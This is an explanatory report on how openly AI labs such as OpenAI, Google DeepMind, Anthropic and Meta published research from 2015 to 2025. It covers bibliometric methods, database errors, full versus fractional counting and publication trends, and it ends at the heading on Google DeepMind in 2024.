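# How open AI labs have been about their research, 2015 to 2025: the evidence from publications

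## What does it mean for an AI lab to be open, and what can be counted?

An AI lab is an organisation that researches artificial intelligence and often also builds products from it. The best-known labs today are companies, some of which publicly committed to sharing their findings at the start of the decade from 2015 to 2025. When OpenAI (2015) announced its launch, its founders wrote that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work, whether as papers, blog posts, or code". Ten years later, a common complaint is that the companies have stopped sharing their research.

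Testing the complaint requires a definition of openness, and a workable one is how much of a lab's research outsiders can read, check and build on. Some of this leaves evidence that can be counted. Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, examines how many papers an organisation produces, who wrote them, where they appeared and how often others cite them.

### The leading labs

The leading labs of the decade, the companies that trained the strongest general AI models, were mainly OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. They are a small part of "industry", which in most studies covers any company whose staff write papers.

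DeepMind is the oldest of them. Its founders launched it in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google merges its DeepMind and Google Brain AI research groups* (2023). Google already had a research group, Google Brain, and the two worked side by side for nine years. Google DeepMind (2023) announced on 20 April 2023 that they would merge under that name. The merger complicates any count that spans it. Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, compared company publications from 2010 to 2023 and counted DeepMind separately from the rest of Google because it had long operated independently. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, counted everything from Google and DeepMind together, so the two sets of figures cover different groups of people.

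Meta, then called Facebook, set up its research lab FAIR in late 2013, according to its piece for the lab's tenth anniversary. OpenAI followed on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit. Anthropic started in 2021 with many former OpenAI employees. In its first funding announcement, on 28 May of that year, Anthropic (2021) described itself as a safety and research company. Safety research is meant to make AI systems less likely to cause harm, while capabilities research is meant to make them more able or more efficient. Anthropic therefore has no publication record for the first half of the decade, and a count of publications from all the leading labs includes a new contributor from 2021, regardless of how much the older labs published.

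### Where a lab's research appears

A researcher can post a preprint, a paper put online before other experts have reviewed it, usually on the free archive arXiv. Most prominent AI papers then go to one of the main peer-reviewed conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI), which are as important in AI as journals are in most sciences. Journal articles are less common and often report results of interest beyond the field. For example, *Science* published DeepMind's paper on AlphaCode, a system that writes computer programs, in 2022.

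Companies also publish on their own websites. A blog post may be an advertisement, a summary of a paper, or a full piece of research that exists nowhere else. When a company releases a new model, it usually also issues a model report, either a technical report or a "system card" describing the model and its tests. Outside experts rarely review these before they are published.

The same work can appear in several of these channels. When Cottier and colleagues compiled their list of company papers, 14% of the entries were duplicates, often the same paper on two websites or similar versions at two venues, and they kept one of each. Researchers also have to decide which channels to count. Strauss and colleagues included research blog posts from Anthropic and OpenAI but left out system cards, product promotions and posts that only repeated a paper. Under that rule, a lab that replaces its paper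 on each new model with a long system card will seem to have published less, even if outsiders have as many pages to read.

The choice of database can matter even more. Many of these studies rely on OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly works that includes most of arXiv but omits papers that companies publish only on their own sites. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex. After collecting the company's research from its website, they credited Anthropic with 62 papers between January 2020 and March 2025, weighting each paper by the share of its authors who were at Anthropic.

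### Four parts of openness

A lab can be open in some respects and closed in others, so it helps to consider four questions separately: whether the lab publishes a piece of work, how soon it does so, how much detail it gives, and which materials it releases with the work.

Even the early promises of openness, which strongly favoured publishing, allowed for an exception. On an undated "About" page from its non-profit years, OpenAI pledged not to keep information private for private benefit. In the same paragraph, it said that it expected, in the long term, to create formal processes for keeping technologies private where there were safety concerns.

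Timing is easy to overlook because a list of papers doesn't show how long a lab waited to publish each one. On FAIR's fifth anniversary, Facebook wrote that its teams publish "early and often", and publishing early matters as much as publishing often. In a field where methods go out of date quickly, a result that a company holds back until competitors have found it independently is much less useful to outsiders, though it adds just as much to the company's paper count.

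A company can disclose much more about one release than another. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), a scorecard of what AI developers disclose, contrasts OpenAI's GPT-4 with Whisper, a speech model the company released a year earlier. OpenAI disclosed few details about GPT-4's design or training data, giving competition and safety as its main reasons. For Whisper, it disclosed many details and also released the weights, the learned numbers that make a trained model work. Any overall verdict on OpenAI's openness would therefore depend on how much weight one gave to the company's strongest model.

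Materials are the things other researchers need in order to use or repeat the work. The list is longer than many people expect. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) includes:

- the datasets for training, validating and testing the model;
- the code that processes the data, trains the model and runs it;
- the code for any benchmark tests;
- the final weights;
- documentation, from research papers to short descriptions of the model and the data.

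Few releases come close to this. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), most models called open provide only the final weights, without the data or source code. Outsiders can run and adapt a model with the weights alone, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that they cannot rebuild it from scratch. Releases can be partial in other ways too. When Meta announced its language model Llama in February 2023, it shared the code and training details but gave the weights only to researchers and officials whose applications it approved.

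The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. It requires developers to release the code, the weights and information about the training data. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025) calls the definition a step forward but argues that AI systems are too complex to be divided simply into open and closed.

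Whether a company releases its model weights is a poor guide to how much else it discloses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for what they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power and the use of their models. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all offered open weights for their main models but averaged 30, which is below the mean for all the companies. IBM and AI21 Labs, which also released weights, averaged 81. The index is only a rough measure of scientific openness, because it also covers matters other than research, such as energy use and user policies.

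### What the five indicators measure

Studies of the question use five main indicators. None was designed to measure openness as a whole.

Paper counts are evidence about the first part of openness, whether labs publish their work at all. They are the simplest indicator and depend the most on the rules about channels and databases.

Author affiliations, the employers that authors list on a paper, identify which papers came from a particular lab. They also show how often company staff write with university researchers and what share of published papers involves a company, which bears on whether work gets published. Definitions of an industry paper also differ. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) classes a paper as industry-affiliated if at least one author works for a company, so a paper by nine professors and one Google engineer counts.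 Databases also attach some papers to the wrong employer or to none.

Methods detail corresponds to the third part. The largest attempt to measure it is that of Coakley and colleagues, who had a language model read 56,800 papers from the main conferences between 2014 and 2024. For the 92% that reported experiments, they recorded the answers to seven yes-or-no questions, which they call reproducibility variables. Does the paper:

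- point to publicly available code?
- use at least one open dataset?
- explain how the authors divided the data, for instance into a part for training and a part for testing?
- set out the algorithm in pseudocode, a step-by-step outline for human readers?
- specify the hardware?
- name the software and its versions?
- describe the experimental set-up?

The method can cover whole conferences, whereas earlier researchers had to read a few hundred papers by hand, but it is coarse. A fragment of code gets the same "yes" as a complete, well-documented package. The model read only the plain text, so it missed anything that appeared only in a figure or a supplement. The item on data needs particular care with companies, because a paper passes if it uses a well-known public dataset, even if the company has released no data of its own.

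The code release rate is the share of experimental papers that point to public code. It belongs to the fourth part, materials, but overlaps with methods detail because code is also one of the seven items. Coakley and colleagues checked whether a paper mentions a link, but did not check that the link still worked. Weights are not among the seven items.

Counting a lab's conference papers is a narrower measure than counting all its papers, because it covers only work that went through peer review at the field's main meetings. If a lab left the conferences and posted everything on arXiv, outsiders could still read its work, perhaps sooner, but no independent reviewers would have checked it before publication.

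The second part, how soon labs publish, therefore has no indicator. Measuring a delay requires the date the researchers finished the work, which companies seldom give. The gap between a preprint and the conference version mostly reflects the conference calendar. Evidence about deliberate delays has to come mainly from people who know the companies' internal publication rules.

A larger gap in publication counts is work that nobody writes up. Much of it goes unpublished for innocent reasons, such as failure. Meta mentions in its anniversary piece that for every breakthrough there were hundreds of ideas that "didn't pan out", and universities have many unpublished failed experiments too. Some unpublished work may be the most valuable work a company does. Strauss and colleagues, drawing partly on press reporting, write that companies increasingly keep research findings internal. A publication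 count can't distinguish failed ideas from trade secrets, because it includes neither.

Work that is never written up can also distort the other indicators, because published papers are not a random sample of the work done. This is called a selection effect. Coakley and colleagues found that company-affiliated papers became better documented relative to academic ones from 2018 onwards, and that their share of papers at the main conferences later fell from its peak. One explanation they offer is that companies now submit mainly work whose code no longer gives them a competitive edge. If that is right, the average company paper could become more open while the companies became less open.

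### Choosing the denominator

Even a perfect count of papers has to be compared with something. Suppose a lab publishes 100 papers in one year and 120 a few years later, while the field triples its output and the lab quadruples its research staff. The lab is publishing more papers, but fewer per researcher and a smaller share of the field's total.

| | First year | Later year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
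| Papers from the lab | 100 | 120 | up 20% |
| Papers in the field | 2,000 | 6,000 | three times as many |
| Researchers at the lab | 50 | 200 | four times as many |
| Lab's share of the field's papers | 5% | 2% | down 60% |
| Papers per researcher | 2 | 0.6 | down 70% |

Suppose a lab publishes 20% more papers while the field's output triples and the lab's own staff quadruples. Whatever the starting numbers, the lab's share of the field's papers falls by 60% and its papers per researcher fall by 70%. The lab could announce a record year while a critic reported a sharp fall in output per researcher, and both would be correct.

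The total number of papers the lab publishes each year shows how much new work from the lab outsiders can read, and that total rose. The lab's share of the field's papers measures influence, in the sense of how much of the public literature comes from the lab. That share can fall simply because everyone else is publishing more, even if the lab is no more secretive. Coakley and colleagues counted 1,206 papers at the main conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. IJCAI did not meet in 2014, so these figures somewhat overstate the growth, but a lab still needed roughly ten times as many papers to keep the same share.

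Papers per researcher is the closest measure of openness, because the number of researchers roughly indicates how much research a lab could have published, but that number is hard to find. OpenAI's early "About" page listed 60 full-time researchers and engineers. The Information reported that the company grew from 375 employees to 770 during 2023, and Tetley (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, put it at about 4,500 in March 2026, with plans for about 8,000. Anthropic had around 40 people in April 2022, and The Information reported that it grew from 85 to 300 during 2023. The later totals include all employees, including salespeople and lawyers. If 100 of the invented lab's 150 new recruits had gone into sales, its research staff would have doubled to 100, and its papers per researcher would have fallen by 40%, to 1.2.

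Cottier and colleagues measured a company's size by counting the different people who appeared as authors on its papers each year, which leaves out sales staff. This works well for comparing the citation impact of labs of different sizes, which was their purpose, but it is a poor way to detect secrecy. Researchers who aren't allowed to publish never appear as authors, so a lab that barred half its researchers from publishing could lose the same proportion of papers and authors, leaving its papers per author unchanged.

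A fall in papers per researcher doesn't prove that a lab is holding results back, even when the staff list is exact. Training a large model takes many more people than most AI experiments did in 2015, and a project with a hundred people may produce only one paper.

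## How is a paper credited to a lab, and how far does the method change the count?

Counting a lab's total papers, its share of the field or its papers per researcher requires first deciding which papers belong to the lab. No official register of company research exists, so each research team compiles its own list. The team chooses a source of papers, finds out where the authors work, merges the different names used for each company, removes duplicates and divides the credit for joint papers. A reasonable choice at a single step can change a company's total by 40% or more.

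### Choosing where to look

OpenAlex inherited much of its content from Microsoft Academic Graph, a similar catalogue that Microsoft launched in 2015 and compiled with software from web pages indexed by its search engine, Bing. On 4 May 2021 Microsoft Research (2021) announced that it would close the service at the end of the year. Priem, Piwowar and Orr (2022), in *OpenAlex*, describe the replacement that their non-profit, OurResearch, then built. It opened in January 2022, and according to *Comparison of metadata with relevance for bibliometrics* (2022) OurResearch planned to carry over the last full copy of Microsoft's data, apart from the patents.

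The changeover left OpenAlex with less publication data for 2022, and to a lesser extent for 2021, than for earlier years, according to Cottier and colleagues. They traced the shortage to Microsoft Academic Graph, which they say added no new entries after May 2021. Microsoft said on the catalogue's page that it would update it every two weeks until the end of 2021, a date that fits better with 2022 being the worse year. With either date, a chart of yearly papers from their download could show companies publishing less in 2021 and 2022 even if they had published more. Anyone looking for the moment when the labs became secretive would look at those years, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Cottier and colleagues kept the incomplete years in their totals, warned that the totals were too low, and checked that their main conclusions also held for earlier periods. A team downloading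 OpenAlex today may find more complete figures for 2022 than they did in 2023.

Researchers also have to decide which subjects to include. Cottier and colleagues took every work that OpenAlex tagged as artificial intelligence or machine learning. To test the tags, they looked for 128 company papers known to be about machine learning and found 125 in their dataset, although the 128 were mostly well-known papers, which databases tend to handle best. To find research on generative AI, Strauss and colleagues searched OpenAlex for titles and abstracts with terms such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer". They also counted all the research on the websites of OpenAI and Anthropic as generative AI, whether or not it used these terms. A robotics paper with none of the terms was therefore included if it was on OpenAI's website but excluded if it came from Google.

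Searching company websites fills some gaps, but Strauss and colleagues did not search Meta's. They credit Meta with 64 papers between January 2020 and March 2025, the same number as OpenAI and about a fifteenth of Google DeepMind's 969. Cottier and colleagues, covering 2010 to mid-2023, counted 3,329 works from Meta, a third as many as the 10,094 from Google excluding DeepMind. The two studies differ in period, subject and counting rule, but those differences seem unlikely to explain why Meta's count is so much lower relative to Google's in the later study. Strauss and colleagues probably missed most of Meta's papers. They looked up each organisation by its number in the Research Organization Registry (ROR), a public list of research institutions, and this method can miss papers that a database has filed under a different office of the same company.

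Conference proceedings are a more complete source, at least for the conferences they cover. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, downloaded 20,549 papers published at AAAI and IJCAI between 2010 and 2023, because the usual databases omit papers from these conferences or record them inaccurately. However, a lab that moved its papers to arXiv would look the same in such a study as one that stopped publishing.

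For recent work, arXiv is the quickest source. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, collected the preprints in its artificial intelligence category, which grew from 12,520 in 2021 to 44,832 in 2025. arXiv's own records seldom include the authors' employers in a usable form, so Maganur and Kejriwal looked each paper up in OpenAlex and used the web version of the paper only if OpenAlex didn't have it. GPT-4o-mini, a language model, then used the names and affiliations to sort the papers into academic, industry, mixed and unknown. A study of arXiv can therefore contain OpenAlex's mistakes about who works where.

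### Finding the authors' employers

Databases usually disagree about how much an institution has published because affiliations are missing, the institution's units are grouped differently, or works are misattributed, according to *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (2026). *An analysis of the suitability of OpenAlex for bibliometric analyses* (2024) notes that several studies have found affiliations missing for a significant number of works in OpenAlex.

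OpenAlex's labels undercounted OpenAI's work unusually badly. Cottier and colleagues found 81 works labelled as OpenAI's, but 236 when they searched the raw text of the affiliations for the company's name. For DeepMind, the same two searches found 801 and 1,182 works. Switching from the labels to the raw text therefore reduced DeepMind's output from about ten times OpenAI's to about five times.

To repair the OpenAI data, they looked up the titles listed on the company's research page in OpenAlex and corrected the affiliations by hand. This added 82 works, for a total of 163. It also raised the average number of OpenAI authors per year from 16 to 31 and cut the company's citations per author by about 40%. The original citation figure was so high partly because OpenAlex had missed about half of the company's authors.

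Some of the mistakes involved very famous papers. OpenAlex's author data for the GPT-3 paper, in which OpenAI presented its 2020 language model, omitted OpenAI. The database also credited OpenAI with AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, three years before the company existed. A journal had reprinted the AlexNet paper in 2017, by which time one of its authors, Ilya Sutskever, worked at OpenAI. OpenAlex also mixed up the authors' affiliations, assigning Sutskever to Google and Geoffrey Hinton to OpenAI. Cottier and colleagues removed the reprint, which had more than 18,000 citations.

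Taking authors' employers from the papers themselves avoids the database's labels, but it is laborious. Yamauchi and Katsurai used a program called GROBID to extract the affiliations from their conference papers and got 25,581 different strings, because authors write the same university's name in many ways. A second program matched most of these to 2,648 names in ROR. For the 3,173 strings without a good match, they combined three automatic methods: a list of known names and keywords, web addresses from Google searches, and a trained classifier. When the methods disagreed, four annotators checked the results, spending about 35 hours on 1,842 institutions.

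They counted an organisation as industry only if ROR, which sorts organisations into eight types, listed it as a "Company". OpenAI's papers would have counted as academic if ROR still listed it as a non-profit.

Yamauchi and Katsurai's count of company papers still looks too low. They report 18,353 papers that involve no company, which leaves at most 2,196, or 11%, that do. Coakley and colleagues had a set of 400 papers from the same two conferences, published between 2013 and 2016, that human annotators had read. Of these, 69, or 17%, had at least one company author. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since a sample of that size puts the true share between about 14% and 21%. The difference in dates should have made Yamauchi and Katsurai's share higher, because they found that joint papers became more common after 2017. Their automatic steps probably missed many companies.

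For preprints, the larger problem is papers whose affiliations can't be identified. In Maganur and Kejriwal's study, GPT-4o-mini classified 87 of 100 test papers correctly, and 93 when it could also use the authors' email domains. Still, affiliations remained unknown for 28% of the papers from 2023 and 37% of those from 2025.

To see what was in this group, Maganur and Kejriwal read 50 unknown papers from each year and then reassigned the rest in the same proportions. The effect on the growth rates was large:

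| | Before reassigning unknown papers | After |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in industry-only papers, 2023 to 2024 | 56% | 105% |
| Growth in mixed papers, 2024 to 2025 | 16% | 48% |

They conclude that the general pattern holds after the correction, and every category does still grow. But the doubling of industry-only papers depends on a handful of papers in the sample. The published percentages imply that the sample of 50 contained three industry-only papers in 2023 and seven in 2024. If there had been five in each year, the corrected growth would have been 56%, the same as before the correction.

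### Merging names and removing duplicates

OpenAlex lists large companies under several names, such as "Microsoft (United States)" and "Microsoft Research (United Kingdom)". Cottier and colleagues used keywords to merge these entries, partly because the labels for individual branches were unreliable. For example, OpenAlex had assigned one well-known paper to "Meta (Israel)", although as far as they knew, its Facebook author had nothing to do with the Israeli office. They also found that OpenAlex had filed nearly all the papers of SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, under "Group Sense". The mistake was consistent, so they only had to change the name.

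Other studies use the company names supplied by their data source. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023) used the names in Microsoft Academic Graph, where "Google" refers to the whole parent company, Alphabet. Google's researchers wrote nearly one in seven of the study's industry papers, and excluding those papers cut the average number of citations to company papers by more than half. How a study defines Google can therefore affect its results for industry as a whole.

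The 2023 merger of DeepMind with Google Brain is the hardest case. A trend line that keeps the two separate throughout, or combines them throughout, at least covers the same people from year to year. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, instead followed the companies' actual structure, counting only DeepMind's papers up to the merger and the combined Google DeepMind's papers afterwards. That suits their purpose, which was to find out what kinds of safety research the labs did over the whole period from January 2022 to July 2024. But a yearly count made this way could rise in 2023 just because it began to include papers by the former Google Brain researchers.

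To remove duplicates, Cottier and colleagues looked for titles that were identical once punctuation was stripped out, and kept the version with the most citations. This works unless a paper's title changed between versions. Strauss and colleagues' data lacked the full record of the paper on InstructGPT, OpenAI's method for training its models to follow instructions, and had only an earlier version with a different title and no citations. The paper has about 13,000 citations and only OpenAI authors. A single bad record like this affects citation counts much more than paper counts. Adding the full record would have raised OpenAI's citation total of 17,709 by nearly three-quarters but left its number of papers unchanged, because the earlier version was already counted.

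The choice of which version of a paper to keep can also change the year in which it is counted. Strauss and colleagues generally preferred the peer-reviewed version to the preprint, so a paper that a lab posts on arXiv in October and presents at a conference the following July will usually count in the later year. If the lab then stops sending papers to conferences, its new preprints count in the year they appear, and the annual count can rise temporarily because it combines them with conference papers first posted the year before.

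### Dividing the credit

Suppose a paper has ten authors. The first is a university student, six more work at universities, two work at Google DeepMind and one works at Microsoft. Under full counting, Google DeepMind and Microsoft each get credit for one whole paper. Under fractional counting, Google DeepMind gets 0.2 of a paper and Microsoft 0.1. If only the first author's affiliation counts, neither company gets any credit.

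Strauss and colleagues tracked five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Their data show how much the choice between full and fractional counting matters.

| Papers, January 2020 to March 2025 | Full counting | Fractional counting | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies: safety and reliability | 383 | 255 | down 33% |
| Companies: other generative AI | 2,157 | 1,272 | down 41% |
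| Companies: total | 2,540 | 1,527 | down 40% |
| Universities: total | 6,899 | 3,578 | down 48% |

Fractional counting cuts the companies' paper count by two-fifths and the universities' count by even more, so the companies' share of all the papers rises from 27% to 30%. The companies' count falls proportionally less for safety papers than for their other papers, because company staff made up a larger share of the authors on the safety papers.

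Some scientists have more than one employer. Strauss and colleagues assigned each author to just one, choosing an institution they were tracking where possible. They would count someone with posts at both Oxford and Google DeepMind entirely as Google DeepMind, because Oxford was not one of the six universities they tracked. This slightly raises the companies' fractional totals.

Cottier and colleagues used full counting and argued that the choice of method made little difference to their results, because only 3.6% of their papers involved more than one of the 25 companies they had selected. That is a good argument for their comparison, which was between companies, but it doesn't apply to credit shared with co-authors at universities. In the data of Strauss and colleagues, two-fifths of the credit for company papers went to authors outside the company.

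The counting rule can change the direction of a trend. A lab's name might appear on 100 papers every year, with its own staff making up half the authors on a typical paper at first. If the lab then stops working with most of its university partners, its staff might make up 80% five years later. Full counting would show no change, while fractional counting would show a rise from 50 papers to 80. Neither figure is wrong, but under fractional counting the lab would seem to be publishing 60% more only because it works less with outside researchers.

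Delaney and colleagues wanted only papers with a strong connection to a company, so they included a paper if the company had published it on its website or if the first author listed the company as an employer. In AI the first author usually does most of the writing, so first authorship is a reasonable sign of who led the work. But counting by first author alone would exclude most papers that companies wrote with universities. Yamauchi and Katsurai identified 1,919 of these joint papers, and in most years about 80% of such papers had a first author from a university, so companies would be credited with roughly 1,500 fewer. The website condition would restore some of them, depending on what each company chose to list.

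The first-author rule suits a study of what the labs themselves are working on, but it leaves out too much for a study of openness. When a company lets its staff publish with a university group, outsiders can read the work regardless of whose name comes first.

### When a language model sorts the papers

Coakley and colleagues also relied on their language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to pick out the industry papers. To find out how often the model was wrong, they drew 160 papers at random and checked them by hand. They report a precision of 92.96%, meaning that about 93% of the papers the model called industry papers really were, and a recall of 97.06%, meaning that the model found about 97% of the real ones. Together with the overall accuracy of 95.62%, these percentages imply the following counts:

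| | Model answered "industry" | Model answered "academic" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really has an industry author | 66 | 2 | 68 |
| Really has none | 5 | 87 | 92 |
| Total | 71 | 89 | 160 |

The true industry share in this sample is 68 out of 160 papers, or 42.5%. The model counted 71, or 44.4%, because it wrongly included five academic papers and missed two industry papers.

An error of two percentage points sounds harmless, and it would be if it stayed the same every year. It doesn't, because the number of mistakes of each kind depends on how many papers of each kind there are. The model missed 2 of 68 industry papers, or 2.9%, and wrongly included 5 of 92 academic papers, or 5.4%. If those rates hold, then:

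measured share = 0.971 × true share + 0.054 × (1 − true share)

When industry papers are rare, there are many academic papers that the model can mislabel as industry and few industry papers that it can miss, so the measured industry share is too high. When industry papers are very common, the measured share is too low.

| True industry share | Measured share | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
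| 10% | 14.6% | +4.6 |
| 30% | 32.9% | +2.9 |
| 42.5% | 44.4% | +1.9 |
| 65% | 65.0% | 0 |
| 80% | 78.7% | −1.3 |

As a result, the classifier makes changes look slightly smaller than they are. If the true share fell from 42.5% to 30%, a drop of 12.5 points, the measured share would fall from 44.4% to 32.9%, a drop of about 11.5 points. If the error rates are constant, the measured share falls only when the true share falls. A reader could also invert the formula to recover the true share from the measured one.

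However, the error rates may not be constant. The 160 papers cover eleven years, or about 15 a year, which is far too few to show whether the model got better or worse at recognising companies. It might recognise Google and Microsoft in any period but mistake a start-up founded in 2023 for a university institute. The rates are also uncertain. Five mistakes in 92 papers are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 12%. At the upper end, with the miss rate unchanged, a true share of 30% would be measured as nearly 38%. The formula is better for judging whether a reported change is large enough to take seriously than for correcting a figure to the nearest percentage point.

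### Checks to make before trusting a trend line

A reader can test most published trends without repeating the study.

- **Look at the universities in the same data.** If their line falls as well, the cause may be the database or the field, not the companies. In the data of Strauss and colleagues, the output of Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington also fell noticeably in the same chart as that of Google DeepMind.
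- **Find out when the data end.** The papers of Cottier and colleagues stop on 1 June 2023 and those of Strauss and colleagues on 31 March 2025, so the final year in each contains five months and three months respectively. Papers from the last full year may also be missing if a database is slow to add them.
- **Search for papers that ought to be there.** Several of these teams have put their data online. If GPT-3 is missing from OpenAI's list, less famous papers probably are too.
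- **Watch the unknown papers.** In the arXiv data of Maganur and Kejriwal, the unknown share rose by seven points between 2024 and 2025. A fall of two or three points in the industry share over the same year could simply mean that more company papers had become unidentifiable.
- **Compare full and fractional counts.** If one rises while the other stays flat, the lab has probably changed whom it writes with more than how much it publishes.
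- **Use the latest version of the study.** Delaney and colleagues first released their results with a fault in their code that had wrongly excluded some relevant arXiv papers. They corrected it in September 2024, but the original version is still online.

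## Did the leading labs publish fewer papers?

Google and Meta published a growing number of papers until at least 2021. OpenAI's count fell between 2020 and 2023, but it published so few papers that the drop could be due to chance. Google DeepMind probably published fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, although the figures date from early 2025, when the databases were still missing some 2024 papers. Published studies provide no good evidence that Anthropic's output fell, or that Meta's has fallen since 2021.

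One dataset has yearly publication counts for hundreds of companies, but its latest years are incomplete and it misses much of Anthropic's work. These conclusions therefore draw on several sets of figures, compiled using different methods.

### Totals by company

Cottier and colleagues made the widest comparison. They chose 25 companies whose staff had written many of the 100,000 most cited works in AI and machine learning or had built notable AI systems, then dropped two that had qualified because of a single outlier. Their dataset contains 66,175 papers from January 2010 to June 2023.

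Google and Microsoft published the most. Google's 10,094 works, not counting DeepMind's, made up about 15% of the total. Huawei came fourth and Tencent sixth. OpenAI had 163, or about one in 400. Google also led a smaller sample in *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications*, with 222 papers to IBM's 150, Microsoft's 110 and Facebook's 80.

Some labs with fewer papers had much more influence per paper. Cottier and colleagues counted the citations each paper received in its year of publication and the next three years, so that older papers had no advantage. OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind had the most citations relative to their number of papers. DeepMind averaged 47 citations a year per author and Microsoft 26. The comparisons between companies were similar in the earlier and later years of the data. Outsiders would probably lose more if OpenAI published ten fewer papers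 than if Microsoft did, although the drop in the number of papers would be the same.

The most useful source for growth rates is the *Private-sector AI-Related Activity Tracker*, a website run until May 2026 by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project linked to Georgetown University. According to ETO's *Documentation*, the project matched papers to companies by authors' stated affiliations and counted each paper in full for every company it matched. The tracker's downloadable dataset gives a count for each company and year. In December 2024 the tracker listed 11,213 AI papers over ten years for Alphabet (Google's parent company), 10,706 for Microsoft and 3,032 for Meta.

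Strauss and colleagues covered a more recent period, but only generative AI, and they used fractional counting. By that measure, Google and DeepMind together published 969 papers, more than any of the six universities in the study. Carnegie Mellon published the most of the six, with 878. Microsoft had 369, and the other three companies had between 62 and 64 each. Because Google and DeepMind wrote nearly two-thirds of the five companies' papers, any trend in the combined total largely reflects their output.

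| | Cottier and colleagues | ETO | Strauss and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2010 to June 2023 | Ten years to 2024 (OpenAI: to 2025) | January 2020 to March 2025 |
| Subject | All AI | All AI | Generative AI |
| Credit for joint papers | Full | Full | Fractional |
| Google | 10,094 (without DeepMind) | 11,213 (all of Alphabet) | 969 (with DeepMind) |
| Meta | 3,329 | 3,032 | 64 |
| OpenAI | 163 | 166 | 64 |
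| Anthropic | Too new to include | 9 | 62 |

Comparing figures across the columns is risky. Cottier and colleagues found 163 OpenAI papers up to June 2023, and ETO found 166 up to 2025. ETO probably missed some of the earlier papers, since Cottier and colleagues had added 82 by hand. That is much more likely than OpenAI having published only three papers in two years.

### Growth at Google and Meta up to 2021

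According to ETO's profile *Alphabet (including Google)*, the number of AI papers the company published grew by an average of 20.8% a year between 2018 and 2021. If the growth was steady, Alphabet published about three-quarters more AI papers in 2021 than in 2018. The count includes thousands of papers, so the increase is too large to be due to chance.

Meta's output grew too. The ETO figures for the same years show average annual growth of 26% in its computer vision papers, 36% in its language papers and 72% in its robotics papers. Robotics started from a low base, with only 126 papers over the whole ten years, but vision and language had more than 800 each.

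Coakley and colleagues found that the main conferences published ten times as many papers in 2024 as in 2014, which is growth of about 26% a year. Google's growth was slightly lower, at 21%, so its share of the field's papers may have fallen even while it published more than ever. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and ETO also counts papers from outside those conferences.

Google did not publish fewer papers in the years just before ChatGPT. If it became less open in those years, it did so in other ways, such as leaving out details or holding back its most valuable results.

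### OpenAI from 2020 to 2023

According to ETO's *OpenAI* profile, the number of AI papers the company published fell by an average of 11% a year between 2020 and 2023.

An average fall of 11% a year implies that OpenAI published at least about 30% fewer papers in 2023 than in 2020. Three equal falls of 11% would leave about 70% of the original number (0.89 × 0.89 × 0.89). Uneven changes with the same average would leave even less, because a percentage gain after a loss applies to a smaller number. For example, a fall of 50% followed by a rise of 50% averages zero but leaves only 75% of the papers.

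But OpenAI published so little that a 30% drop amounts to only a few papers. ETO found 166 OpenAI papers in about ten years, or roughly 17 a year. A fall from 20 papers in 2020 to 14 in 2023, for example, would fit both that average and the 30% drop.

Chance alone often produces a difference of that size. If a coin toss decided which of the two years each of OpenAI's 34 papers came out in, a split at least as uneven as 20 and 14, in either direction, would occur 39% of the time (a two-sided p-value of about 0.39). Researchers usually look for a p-value below 0.05 before treating a difference as more than chance.

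The same percentage fall would be strong evidence at a larger lab. If a company went from 200 papers to 140, the p-value would be about 0.001. The smaller the lab, the bigger the fall has to be:

| Papers in the first year | Papers in the later year for p below 0.05 | Fall needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 or fewer | 60% |
| 50 | 31 or fewer | 38% |
| 200 | 161 or fewer | 20% |
| 1,000 | 913 or fewer | 9% |

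The real thresholds are probably higher, because the calculation treats every paper as a separate event. Papers tend to come in groups, which makes yearly counts vary more than coin tosses do. One team may finish three papers from a single project in the same month, or a conference deadline may fall just before or just after the end of the year.

Anyone who compares many pairs of years will find some large falls in paper counts by chance. ETO didn't choose its period to make OpenAI look bad, since it uses the latest three years of complete data for every company. But a critic who chose to compare OpenAI's best year with a later bad one would need a much stricter statistical test.

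The figures for individual subjects suggest that OpenAI changed what it worked on. Its robotics papers fell by an average of 50% a year between 2020 and 2023, while its papers on computer vision and language, the areas closest to its products, increased. If OpenAI did publish less overall, the drop did not come from those two areas. The change of subject may explain it, but these numbers are even smaller, with only 18 robotics papers in the whole ten years.

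Papers are also a small part of what OpenAI publishes. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a study of how the company writes about ethics and safety, collected 180 publications and 424 web articles from 2015 to 2025. A fall in ETO's data could therefore reflect a move from papers to web articles.

OpenAI may therefore have published fewer papers per year, but the figures are too weak to show either a decline or steady output. If a lab publishes about 17 papers a year, two yearly counts are not enough to prove that it cut its output by a third.

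### Google DeepMind in 2024

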